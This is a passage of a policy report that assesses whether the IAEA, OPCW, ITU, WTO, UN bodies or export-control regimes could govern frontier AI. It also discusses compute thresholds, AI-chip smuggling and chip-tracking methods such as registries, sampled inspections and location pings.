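| 10 times (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^19 |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^14 |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 25 after one year and about six billion after seven. The last column is not a forecast, since progress of tenfold a year would imply that by year seven one H100 could train the equivalent of a 10^26 model in about seven hours, using one two-hundredth of the compute that went into GPT-2 in 2019.

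Gains in efficiency probably shrink as compute falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design at small scale. The modern design's advantage grew with the size of the run: it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times. If this pattern is general, the threshold would fall more slowly the lower it got. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and they did not test better training data, which may account for most of the recent gains and can help small models as well. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate because it counts only the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. That is an extreme way to measure progress in general, but a treaty meant to stop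 anyone from reaching a dangerous ability would have to account for those models.

The exact rate of algorithmic progress is not crucial for a treaty, because even if efficiency only doubles each year, a compute threshold would be 128 times too high after seven years.

Meanwhile, frontier models are being trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models, many of them unremarkable by then, and still miss new models that had the abilities it was meant to catch but used less compute. Raising it would keep the list short but stop covering older abilities, and lowering it would bring in small companies and universities.

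Existing proposals show how awkward it is to choose a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A single H100 could reach the lowest in about a month. One draft would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25, and Grok 4's training has since used about twenty times that. The proposals provide for revision. In one, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Two researchers cited in the paper want reviews as often as every couple of months, faster than any of the treaty procedures for updating rules.

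Arms controllers have had a similar problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could see. Both then put several warheads on each missile, so the danger grew even though the launcher count remained accurate.

### What stays countable, and for which risks

Governments can count the hardware behind the first model to reach a new ability, because that model will usually need a great deal of compute in a very large data centre. This should hold until about 2030 if chip industry forecasts are right, but it would end sooner if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that such distributed training would weaken the case for controls based on compute.

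| Risk | What governments could count | How long the count would help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Large data centres and the largest training runs | Until about 2030, if the danger appears first in the largest models |
| Military destabilisation | Each state's total computing power | Until about 2030 for large systems; hardly at all for the small models that guide weapons |
| Cyberattacks | The first models with a new hacking ability | About four to seven months, until open-weight models catch up |
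| Biological and chemical weapons | The first models that give substantial help | Probably months, though the lag for this ability is less well measured |
| Manipulation | Very little | Open-weight models already write persuasive text |

A count would delay misuse by a few months, which would help more against some risks than others. Software companies can use that time to find and repair flaws, which was the purpose of Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. No similar repair protects people from a new pathogen, and vaccines usually take longer than four months.

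The scores below are for the instruments that treaties commonly have, since each possible host has only some of them.

| Proposal | 2. Usable instruments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HFC limits, 2016 | Met | Caps, licences and reports all worked in tonnes |
| Records of advanced chips and large data centres | Met | There are few makers and a workable common unit |
| Limits on training, releasing or using frontier AI | Partly met | Inspectors could count the largest training runs, but not cheap later ones or copies of a published model |
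| Audits and incident reports for frontier AI | Partly met | Reporting duties carry over, but inspectors who weigh materials would have to learn to test how a model behaves |

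## Does any existing treaty body fit frontier AI as a whole?

Inspectors who count chips or audit developers would need an organisation to employ them. Governments have built most treaty organisations around one kind of thing, such as nuclear material for the IAEA, toxic chemicals for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and radio waves and networks for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A frontier model is none of these, and its developer cannot know in advance whether a customer will ask it to write software, modify a protein or plan an air strike.

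Economists call a technology with this many uses a general-purpose technology, and their usual examples are electricity and the computer. No treaty covers electricity as a whole. Governments made separate agreements about particular uses, beginning with the telegraph. They could divide frontier AI in the same way, and to some extent already do. They are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, and an attack with an AI-designed nerve agent would be a matter for the OPCW. *International AI Institutions* describes proposals for a "decentralized but coordinated" approach, in which bodies such as the ITU and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation each extend their own work on AI.

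Dividing the work among existing treaties would leave no obvious body to handle loss of control, because that danger comes from how the model itself behaves and depends little on the field where people use it. It would also split up testing that a developer does together. One team can test a model for hacking skill, chemical knowledge and deception in the same few weeks before a release, but four treaty bodies would each want their own report and might each send their own auditors.

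A single body can sometimes cover a wide range of uses, though. The IAEA works with hospitals that treat tumours with radioactive isotopes, farmers who release insects sterilised by radiation, and power companies that run reactors. It can do this because anyone who wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can track those materials whatever the owner uses them for. A single body for frontier AI would need a similar way to track something that every use of AI depends on.

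Of the eight conditions, shared activity (condition 1), legal and organisational room (condition 7) and the cost of leaving the issue out (condition 8) vary most with the choice of host. Affordable restraint, agreed harm and manageable pace would score much the same at any of the bodies below, because they depend on the technology and the interests of the United States and China.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

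The IAEA's inspectors work much like a bank's auditors. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a record of its material, the government reports the figures to the agency, and inspectors visit to weigh, sample and compare. They then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should finish with 110. If inspectors find 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month.

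Stock accounting does not work for a model. A thief who copies the model file leaves the original in place, so the closing stock is correct and the amount unaccounted for is zero. A monthly check would also come too late, since copying takes hours at most. The method can work for chips, because a stolen chip would be missing from the rack.

The agency also has its weakest rights in the countries that matter most for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, have no such duty. They have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, but the agency inspects only a few of them. If governments extended these arrangements to AI, inspectors would have full access in Japan and Brazil but very little in the United States or China.

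The agency's statute is another obstacle. It gives the agency the task of spreading the benefits of atomic energy while keeping its own assistance out of military programmes. One clause is broader and lets the agency apply safeguards, at the parties' request, to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". Governments relied on that kind of freedom when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency its main job without amending the statute. An AI treaty could likewise try to name the IAEA as its inspectorate. But a government that disliked the plan could easily raise the legal objection that the clause belongs to a statute about atomic energy.

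An amendment would remove the doubt. Two-thirds of the members voting at the agency's general conference would have to approve it, and two-thirds of all members would then have to accept it under their domestic procedures. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment that would merely enlarge the agency's board, and 25 years later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect.

The IAEA's existing work already guards against one AI risk. A model might help a group design a bomb, but the group would still need nuclear material, and getting it has always been the hardest step. The agency can also advise plant operators on AI-assisted hacking, and in December 2025 it held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy.

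Hardly anyone has asked the IAEA to do more than serve as a model. The OpenAI founders and Guterres wanted a new body that resembled it. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres also called for something similar, AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

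Many critics think comparisons between AI and nuclear technology do more harm than good. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI research, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI also develops faster than institutions can respond.

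Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a similar case in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), calling an IAEA for AI unlikely. He argued that developers may keep their most advanced work secret, while many people use the products and build them into other systems. He thought it technically almost impossible to check compliance with a comprehensive ban.

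The objection about private companies is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA inspects Japan's privately owned power reactors. The Japanese government agreed to the inspections and made the companies cooperate. The objection about software is the strongest. Software can be copied, and the IAEA's main check is to account for material that can only be in one place at a time.

Defenders of the comparison mostly accept these differences. Hatz answers that researchers often use nuclear history for purposes that don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology, such as borrowing concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, drew on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will strike first if the other can still destroy it. They proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence because each could attack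 the other's AI infrastructure.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz still finds the failed plan useful because serious politicians once considered giving up control of the most powerful technology of their day, which makes it easier to discuss equally bold proposals for AI.

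This defence justifies studying nuclear history but does little to justify making the IAEA the host. Although we can learn from the Baruch Plan even if AI is nothing like uranium, asking the IAEA to inspect AI companies makes sense only if its methods would work on them. Hatz lists the criticism of an "IAEA for AI" among the lessons about what will not work.

Baker, another of the scholars she reviews, goes further than most defenders. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear verification states have already managed, provided inspectors concentrate on hardware such as chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. If he is right, the comparison supports a treaty on hardware, but it offers little help with models that companies have already trained.

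Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful about consent, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar bargain over AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

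The Chemical Weapons Convention handles breadth better than the nuclear treaties do. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it has also killed people in Syria's civil war, so the convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Even an agent on none of the treaty's lists is illegal as a weapon.

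Governments could copy this approach for AI by banning the use of any model for certain purposes. They would not have to define "frontier", and the ban would not go out of date with the next release. But such a ban depends on evidence of intent. Chemical inspectors can infer intent from equipment and quantities, such as tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients at a factory with no customers. Inspectors could not infer it from a model's file, which is the same whoever holds it and whatever they plan to do with it. The ban also would not cover loss of control, because in that case no person intends the harm.

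The OPCW could deal with AI-designed poisons under its present rules. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had taken a model built to find medicines and rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the production of any of them as a weapon. Its members also promise not to assist anyone "in any way" with such work, and they must extend the ban to people and companies on their territory. Without amending the convention, members could agree to interpret these duties as requiring each government to stop AI developers from supplying such help.

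The organisation has begun to study the subject. It held a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, and its scientific advisers have since run a working group on it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rights are better than the IAEA's in one respect, because they apply equally to the United States and China. Any member may demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The host country may cover sensitive equipment during the visit if it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. AI companies worried about trade secrets would want the same protection. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how one would go.

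To take on frontier AI in general, the members would have to amend the convention. An amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all members, and a single vote against blocks it. The organisation is also small, with about 500 staff and an annual budget of under €100 million, roughly a tenth of what the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at 2022 prices. Most of its inspectors know chemical plants, so it would have to train them to test a model's behaviour or hire people who already can.

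Scholars usually cite the convention as a precedent for new agreements, especially on military AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, also argue from past experience that governments have managed global risks ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

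### The International Telecommunication Union

Of the four bodies, the ITU has done the most on AI. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it is now the UN agency that manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits (Alexander 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Some of its rules are binding, and a twelve-member board interprets the radio regulations and settles disputes over them. The United States and China both won seats on the board in November 2026. The ITU's technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, but some are very widely used, such as the format for the certificates that web browsers use to check the identity of websites.

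The ITU's work on AI rests on Resolution 214, which its members adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The United States and Canada jointly proposed it, and there was also a European proposal. By the 2026 conference in Doha, the United States had reversed its position. According to Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published by CircleID, it wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, delete references to shared concerns and prohibit any ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation or ethics. Five other proposals, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, contained modest changes.

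The conference ended on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that representatives of 179 of the 194 member states attended, and 158 signed the final acts. Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the priorities announced for AI, which were to promote "secure and interoperable use", support international standards and good practice for communications technology, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

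The expansion seems to be in standards and training. The announced priorities do not include testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what developers may do. This could mean that the American ban succeeded, or that members chose subjects nobody objected to. The public could not immediately tell which explanation was right, because the ITU restricted the provisional final acts to authorised users.

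The same conference passed the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. Lunar missions need radio frequencies and orbits, and the ITU already allocates both, so its members could apply instruments they had used for decades. They have no such instrument for AI, because a developer does not need the ITU's permission to train or release a model.

With its existing powers, the ITU could usefully standardise the format of incident reports, the marks that identify AI-generated images, or how an AI agent proves who it is acting for. It can also bring people together. Its AI for Good summit and a related forum drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

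Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that standards bodies make the real rules when treaties are out of reach, and that China has understood this better than other countries. In the article, the chair of the ITU's study group on cybersecurity complains that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He has a point about influence, since whoever writes a standard can favour their own products. But a standard only specifies how a company should do something, and cannot require it to hold back a model.

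For that, members would need a binding text, and the obvious one to revise is the International Telecommunication Regulations, last renegotiated in 2012. That meeting split over the internet, and the United States and many of its allies refused to sign the result. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) opposes any substantive revision and supports AI work only "within its mandate". The United States asked for no change to the ITU's constitution and convention, and its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) argues that members could alter policy through more dynamic mechanisms. That leaves resolutions, which are quick and need no ratification, but members suspect each other of using them to enlarge the agency's powers by stealth. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) treats this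 as a central question for internet governance at the Doha conference.

The ITU is also short of money. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* records that it has asked for extra funds for its AI activities, while the EU wants no nominal increase in the unit used to set members' contributions. The American proposal on AI suggests that a new dispute may replace the old ones over the internet, though Alexander, a former American official, thinks those are fading and that the agency can turn to less contentious work.

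### The World Trade Organization

A voluntary ITU standard can gain force through trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country could therefore face a complaint if it wrote an unusual rule for AI products, but would be fairly safe if it followed the standard. Members must also give notice of draft regulations that may affect trade, as the European Union did for its AI Act in 2021. The WTO can continue to do this without any changes.

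The main attraction of the WTO is its penalties. If a panel finds that a member has broken the rules and the member does not comply, the complaining country may raise tariffs against it. In the early 1990s this was enough to bring in intellectual property, a subject at least as far from tariffs as AI safety is. A UN agency already administered treaties on patents and copyright but could not punish violations. The United States, Europe and Japan pressed for an agreement inside the trade system, and developing countries accepted it as part of a package that also promised them better market access for their textiles and farm goods.

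No prominent proposal would give the WTO responsibility for all of frontier AI, but some would use trade to enforce rules made elsewhere. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries' oversight of civilian AI. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. These bans would probably lead to complaints at the WTO, so its members would have to accept the bans even if another body did the certifying.

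The WTO's penalties would fit AI badly. A member may retaliate only in proportion to the trade it has lost. When a partner breaks a promise on tariffs, the member can count its lost exports and raise its own tariffs to match. But if a country lets a company release a dangerous model, its partners lose no exports until something goes wrong, so the permitted retaliation would be close to zero. The members would have to write a different formula and agree on how to value the risk from an unsafe model before it has hurt anyone.

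WTO rules on AI would also run into the security exception. Members may take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods for military use and emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies. When China complained in December 2022 about American controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to decide. Both countries regard frontier models as a security matter, and either could give the same answer to escape an AI rule it disliked.

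The WTO's appeal system has not worked since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the dispute unresolved. New rules need consensus among 166 members, who took 21 years to agree on limits to harmful fishing subsidies. They reached that agreement in 2022, and it took effect in September 2025. Still, the fishing agreement shows that members can use the WTO to deal with damage to something other than trade.

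### The scores

| Candidate | 1. Shared activity | 7. Legal and organisational room | 8. Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Not met: developers need no nuclear material to make or run a model | Not met: the statute concerns atomic energy, and the inspectors' main method fails on files | Partly met: AI could help attackers to hack nuclear plants, but bomb-makers would still need the material |
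| OPCW | Partly met: the ban covers AI-designed poisons, but not AI developers or other uses | Not met: one vote can stop an amendment, and the staff are mostly experts on chemicals | Met: models that help novices make poisons undermine the treaty's main purpose |
| ITU | Partly met: AI products run over the networks its members coordinate, but it does not regulate models | Partly met: members have given it work on AI standards, but the United States opposes any role in regulation | Partly met: AI-assisted attacks threaten networks, though spectrum and orbits are hardly affected |
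| WTO | Partly met: companies trade chips and AI services, but the rules concern governments' barriers to trade, not safety | Partly met: members can add agreements by consensus, but the penalties do not suit safety | Not met: unsafe AI does little damage to open trade, and strict limits might do more |

The OPCW has the strongest reason to act on frontier AI, but it is less free to change its treaty than any other body. The ITU has the most freedom to change its own, but mainly because its members require so little of each other on AI.

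The scores would be higher for parts of the problem. The OPCW would meet condition 1 for chemical misuse alone, and the ITU would meet conditions 1 and 7 for communications standards. The scores would not rise much if two or three of these bodies worked together, because none has authority over a company's decision to train or release a model.

### Could a body with a wider mandate do better?

Each of the four bodies covers a particular subject, and frontier AI extends beyond it. The main organs of the UN aren't limited in this way. The General Assembly may discuss almost anything, and it set up its scientific panel on AI by resolution, without a new treaty. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the UN has become a leading force in the response to AI.

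The UN also has a direct interest in the subject. According to Arete News, UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. Arete News describes the episode as a "rogue AI" incident. The UN therefore has a better claim than the IAEA or the WTO on condition 8.

Members can still narrow a broad mandate when they use it. The Assembly could have asked its panel to study military AI but chose to exclude it. Disputes unrelated to AI can also affect the work of a forum that covers every subject. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel's members because one of them was Russian. The Assembly's resolutions also do not bind governments. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international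 regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump used his speech there in September 2026 to oppose any international regulation of AI.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, and it decides for itself what counts as a threat to peace. In April 2004 it used this power on a problem that crossed several treaties. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously, obliges all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It applied at once, without ratification, even to states that had never joined the relevant treaties. The Council could pass a similar resolution requiring every government to make its AI developers report serious incidents or secure their model files, regardless of how the models were used. The subject is already before the Council, which Altman addressed in September 2026.

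The specialised bodies are therefore too narrow to take on the whole problem. The Security Council is broad enough, but it has other weaknesses. It has no inspectors of its own for such a task, and the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 relies on a handful of experts and on governments' own reports. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia each have a veto, so the Council would pass only what all five could accept. They accepted Resolution 1540 in 2004 because it was aimed at terrorists, whereas a rule on frontier AI would apply first to companies in the United States and China. Many smaller countries also already disliked having the Council legislate for them.

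The Security Council veto would at least make opposition to an AI rule more visible, because a government would have to vote against the rule itself. At the OPCW or the IAEA, it can argue instead that the subject lies outside the treaty.

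## Could the computing-hardware part be attached to an existing regime?

Governments restricted computer exports long before large AI models existed. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members began negotiating a replacement in 1993 and agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The new group admitted Russia and no longer had a named enemy. AI chips fall within its scope, so adding them could in principle require only a change to its control list.

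### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods such as lasers, machine tools and electronics. Members agree to require an export licence for everything listed, but each government decides whether to grant one. Because the arrangement is not a treaty, members can add an item at their December meeting in Vienna without ratifying anything, and then write the change into their own rules. Many governments outside the group copy the lists.

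Wassenaar's dual-use list has covered computers from the beginning. It applies to those above a set speed, which members have repeatedly raised as ordinary computers got faster. They therefore have long experience in measuring computing power and revising a threshold for it. The current measure would not suit AI, because it counts the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, while AI chips mostly use lower-precision numbers. But rewriting the formula would be routine work for Wassenaar's technical experts.

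Getting the new formula adopted is harder, because any of the 42 members can block a change, and Russia is a member. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, write that Russia has been vetoing new list items at Wassenaar and in two similar groups, one for missiles and one for nuclear goods. A briefing by the law firm Covington, *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), gives the same account. Members deliberate in confidence, so the public evidence for the vetoes comes from other governments and from researchers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) is at least consistent with this account. The changes it names concern lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, among other things, but not AI chips.

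The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership is also an awkward fit for chip controls. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea belong, which brings in Nvidia, ASML and most of the memory makers. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, does not, and neither do Singapore and Malaysia, which are centres of the chip trade. China applied in the 2000s, but members worried about its proliferation record and China lost interest. Even the United States has pulled back. According to Bromley and Maletta, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

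### Matching controls outside the group

Wassenaar members that want new controls have started adopting them nationally. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* dates this practice to 2024 and calls it an early step towards a new regime, which would probably exclude Russia (the "minus one"). In September 2024 the Commerce Department set up a framework under which exporters of certain goods, including some chipmaking equipment, no longer need an American licence if the destination country has adopted equivalent controls. A government could therefore make trade in these goods easier by adopting such controls.

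The European Union has had to be more inventive, because its law gives the European Commission little scope to add controls that the international groups have not agreed. In September 2026 the Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU list, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that some additions came from the groups' decisions and others from commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. Bromley and Maletta point out that Wassenaar's members had discussed semiconductor controls there before adopting them at home. So its experts still do useful drafting, even when the full group can't adopt the result.

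American controls on AI chips go much further than Wassenaar's lists. Nvidia needs a Commerce Department licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers, and China has put up its own barriers because it prefers domestic suppliers. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre products in China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). The United States still licenses an older chip, the H200, case by case.

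Congress is close to tightening these rules by statute. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop companies from selling chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to apply American restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

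### How many chips slip through

At the Senate hearing that same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A week earlier, the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of helping to move Nvidia chips to China.

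Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

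All of that money would have bought about 73,000 H100 chips at their 2022 price of $34,000. They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days. The true number must be lower, since the money also paid for the rest of the servers, and the charges are unproven. But even half as many chips could complete such a run in under three months, though they would be only about 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Smuggling on this scale can defeat a rule against training models of a given size while leaving American companies far ahead.

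The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for detecting the diversion of exported AI chips. The options include inspections, statements by the companies and "pings", which are signals exchanged between a chip and a server to work out where the chip is. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out a weakness in that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill describes the inspections as "periodic", and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first.

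Industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has since deployed its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, though Huang told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept it.

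### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes turning these export controls into an international agreement. His Secure Chips Agreement follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that came into compliance could buy chips again.

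Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the chips covered by the agreement make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Because each generation goes out of date within a few years, a state could not simply stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. Belfield also expects states that regulate their own developers to refuse chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by not regulating them.

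He proposes building the agreement in four phases. The division into old and new law below is a judgement based mainly on American and EU controls.

| Phase | What governments would do | Existing controls they could extend | New law they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registry | Give every advanced chip an identity number and log each transfer | Export licences that oblige sellers to report | A duty to report chips sold at home |
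| 2. Chain of custody | Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit owners at random | Checks on foreign buyers | Powers to inspect domestic data centres, and to admit foreign inspectors |
| 3. On-chip features | Require chips to prove their location or to refuse certain uses | Conditions on exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would add | Rules for chips sold at home, and an agreement on who controls the features |
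| 4. Link to an AI agency | Withhold chips from states that fail its safeguards | Refusal of licences | The agency, its safeguards, and in some countries a legal ground for refusing exports on AI safety |

The first three phases would strengthen the present controls, and governments might well adopt them just to catch smugglers. The safety rule comes only in the fourth phase, which needs a new agency that Belfield says could take decades to build. Existing regimes could therefore track chips, but setting conditions for obtaining them would require something close to a new treaty.

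Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, when he could cite assessments that smuggling was "relatively small and insignificant". Later events have made that view outdated and strengthened the case for his first two phases, since a registry would have given investigators a record of the last company responsible for each missing chip.

### What inspectors could check

A registry is the easiest of the methods to start. Belfield thinks six companies could supply a minimal one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Huang's testimony suggests that this would be too few, because Nvidia loses track of its chips after the first sale. The registry would also have to include server makers and the smaller companies that rent out computing power. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

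Inspectors visiting a data centre would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one proves to be missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. If 10 per cent are missing, 29 chips are enough. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the site, so a small team could check a very large one. The method works only if the operator cannot forge identity numbers or borrow chips for the day, and it would not reveal unregistered chips. Officials already check some foreign buyers of controlled goods, so chip counts could begin fairly soon. However, inspectors have no established way to confirm what a data centre is computing without seeing its owner's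 trade secrets.

Power use would help to find sites that a state had not declared. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 29,000 chips that could complete a 10^26 run in 100 days would need roughly 40 megawatts with cooling, as much as a town. Grid operators would notice that demand, and the substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Power monitoring can already find large buildings, but it reveals little about what happens inside them, since inspectors cannot tell from a meter whether a site is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A single run would also be hard to pick out at the large sites companies now build. Belfield's paper shows an Amazon campus planned for 960 megawatts, of which such a run would use about 4 per cent. As training becomes more efficient, producing a model of the same ability will eventually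 need no more electricity than a few houses use.

On-chip reporting would do the most, but its parts are at very different stages of development. CSET judges that the most workable way to track chips is location pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. A chip in mainland China would need at least 13 milliseconds, however good its connection.

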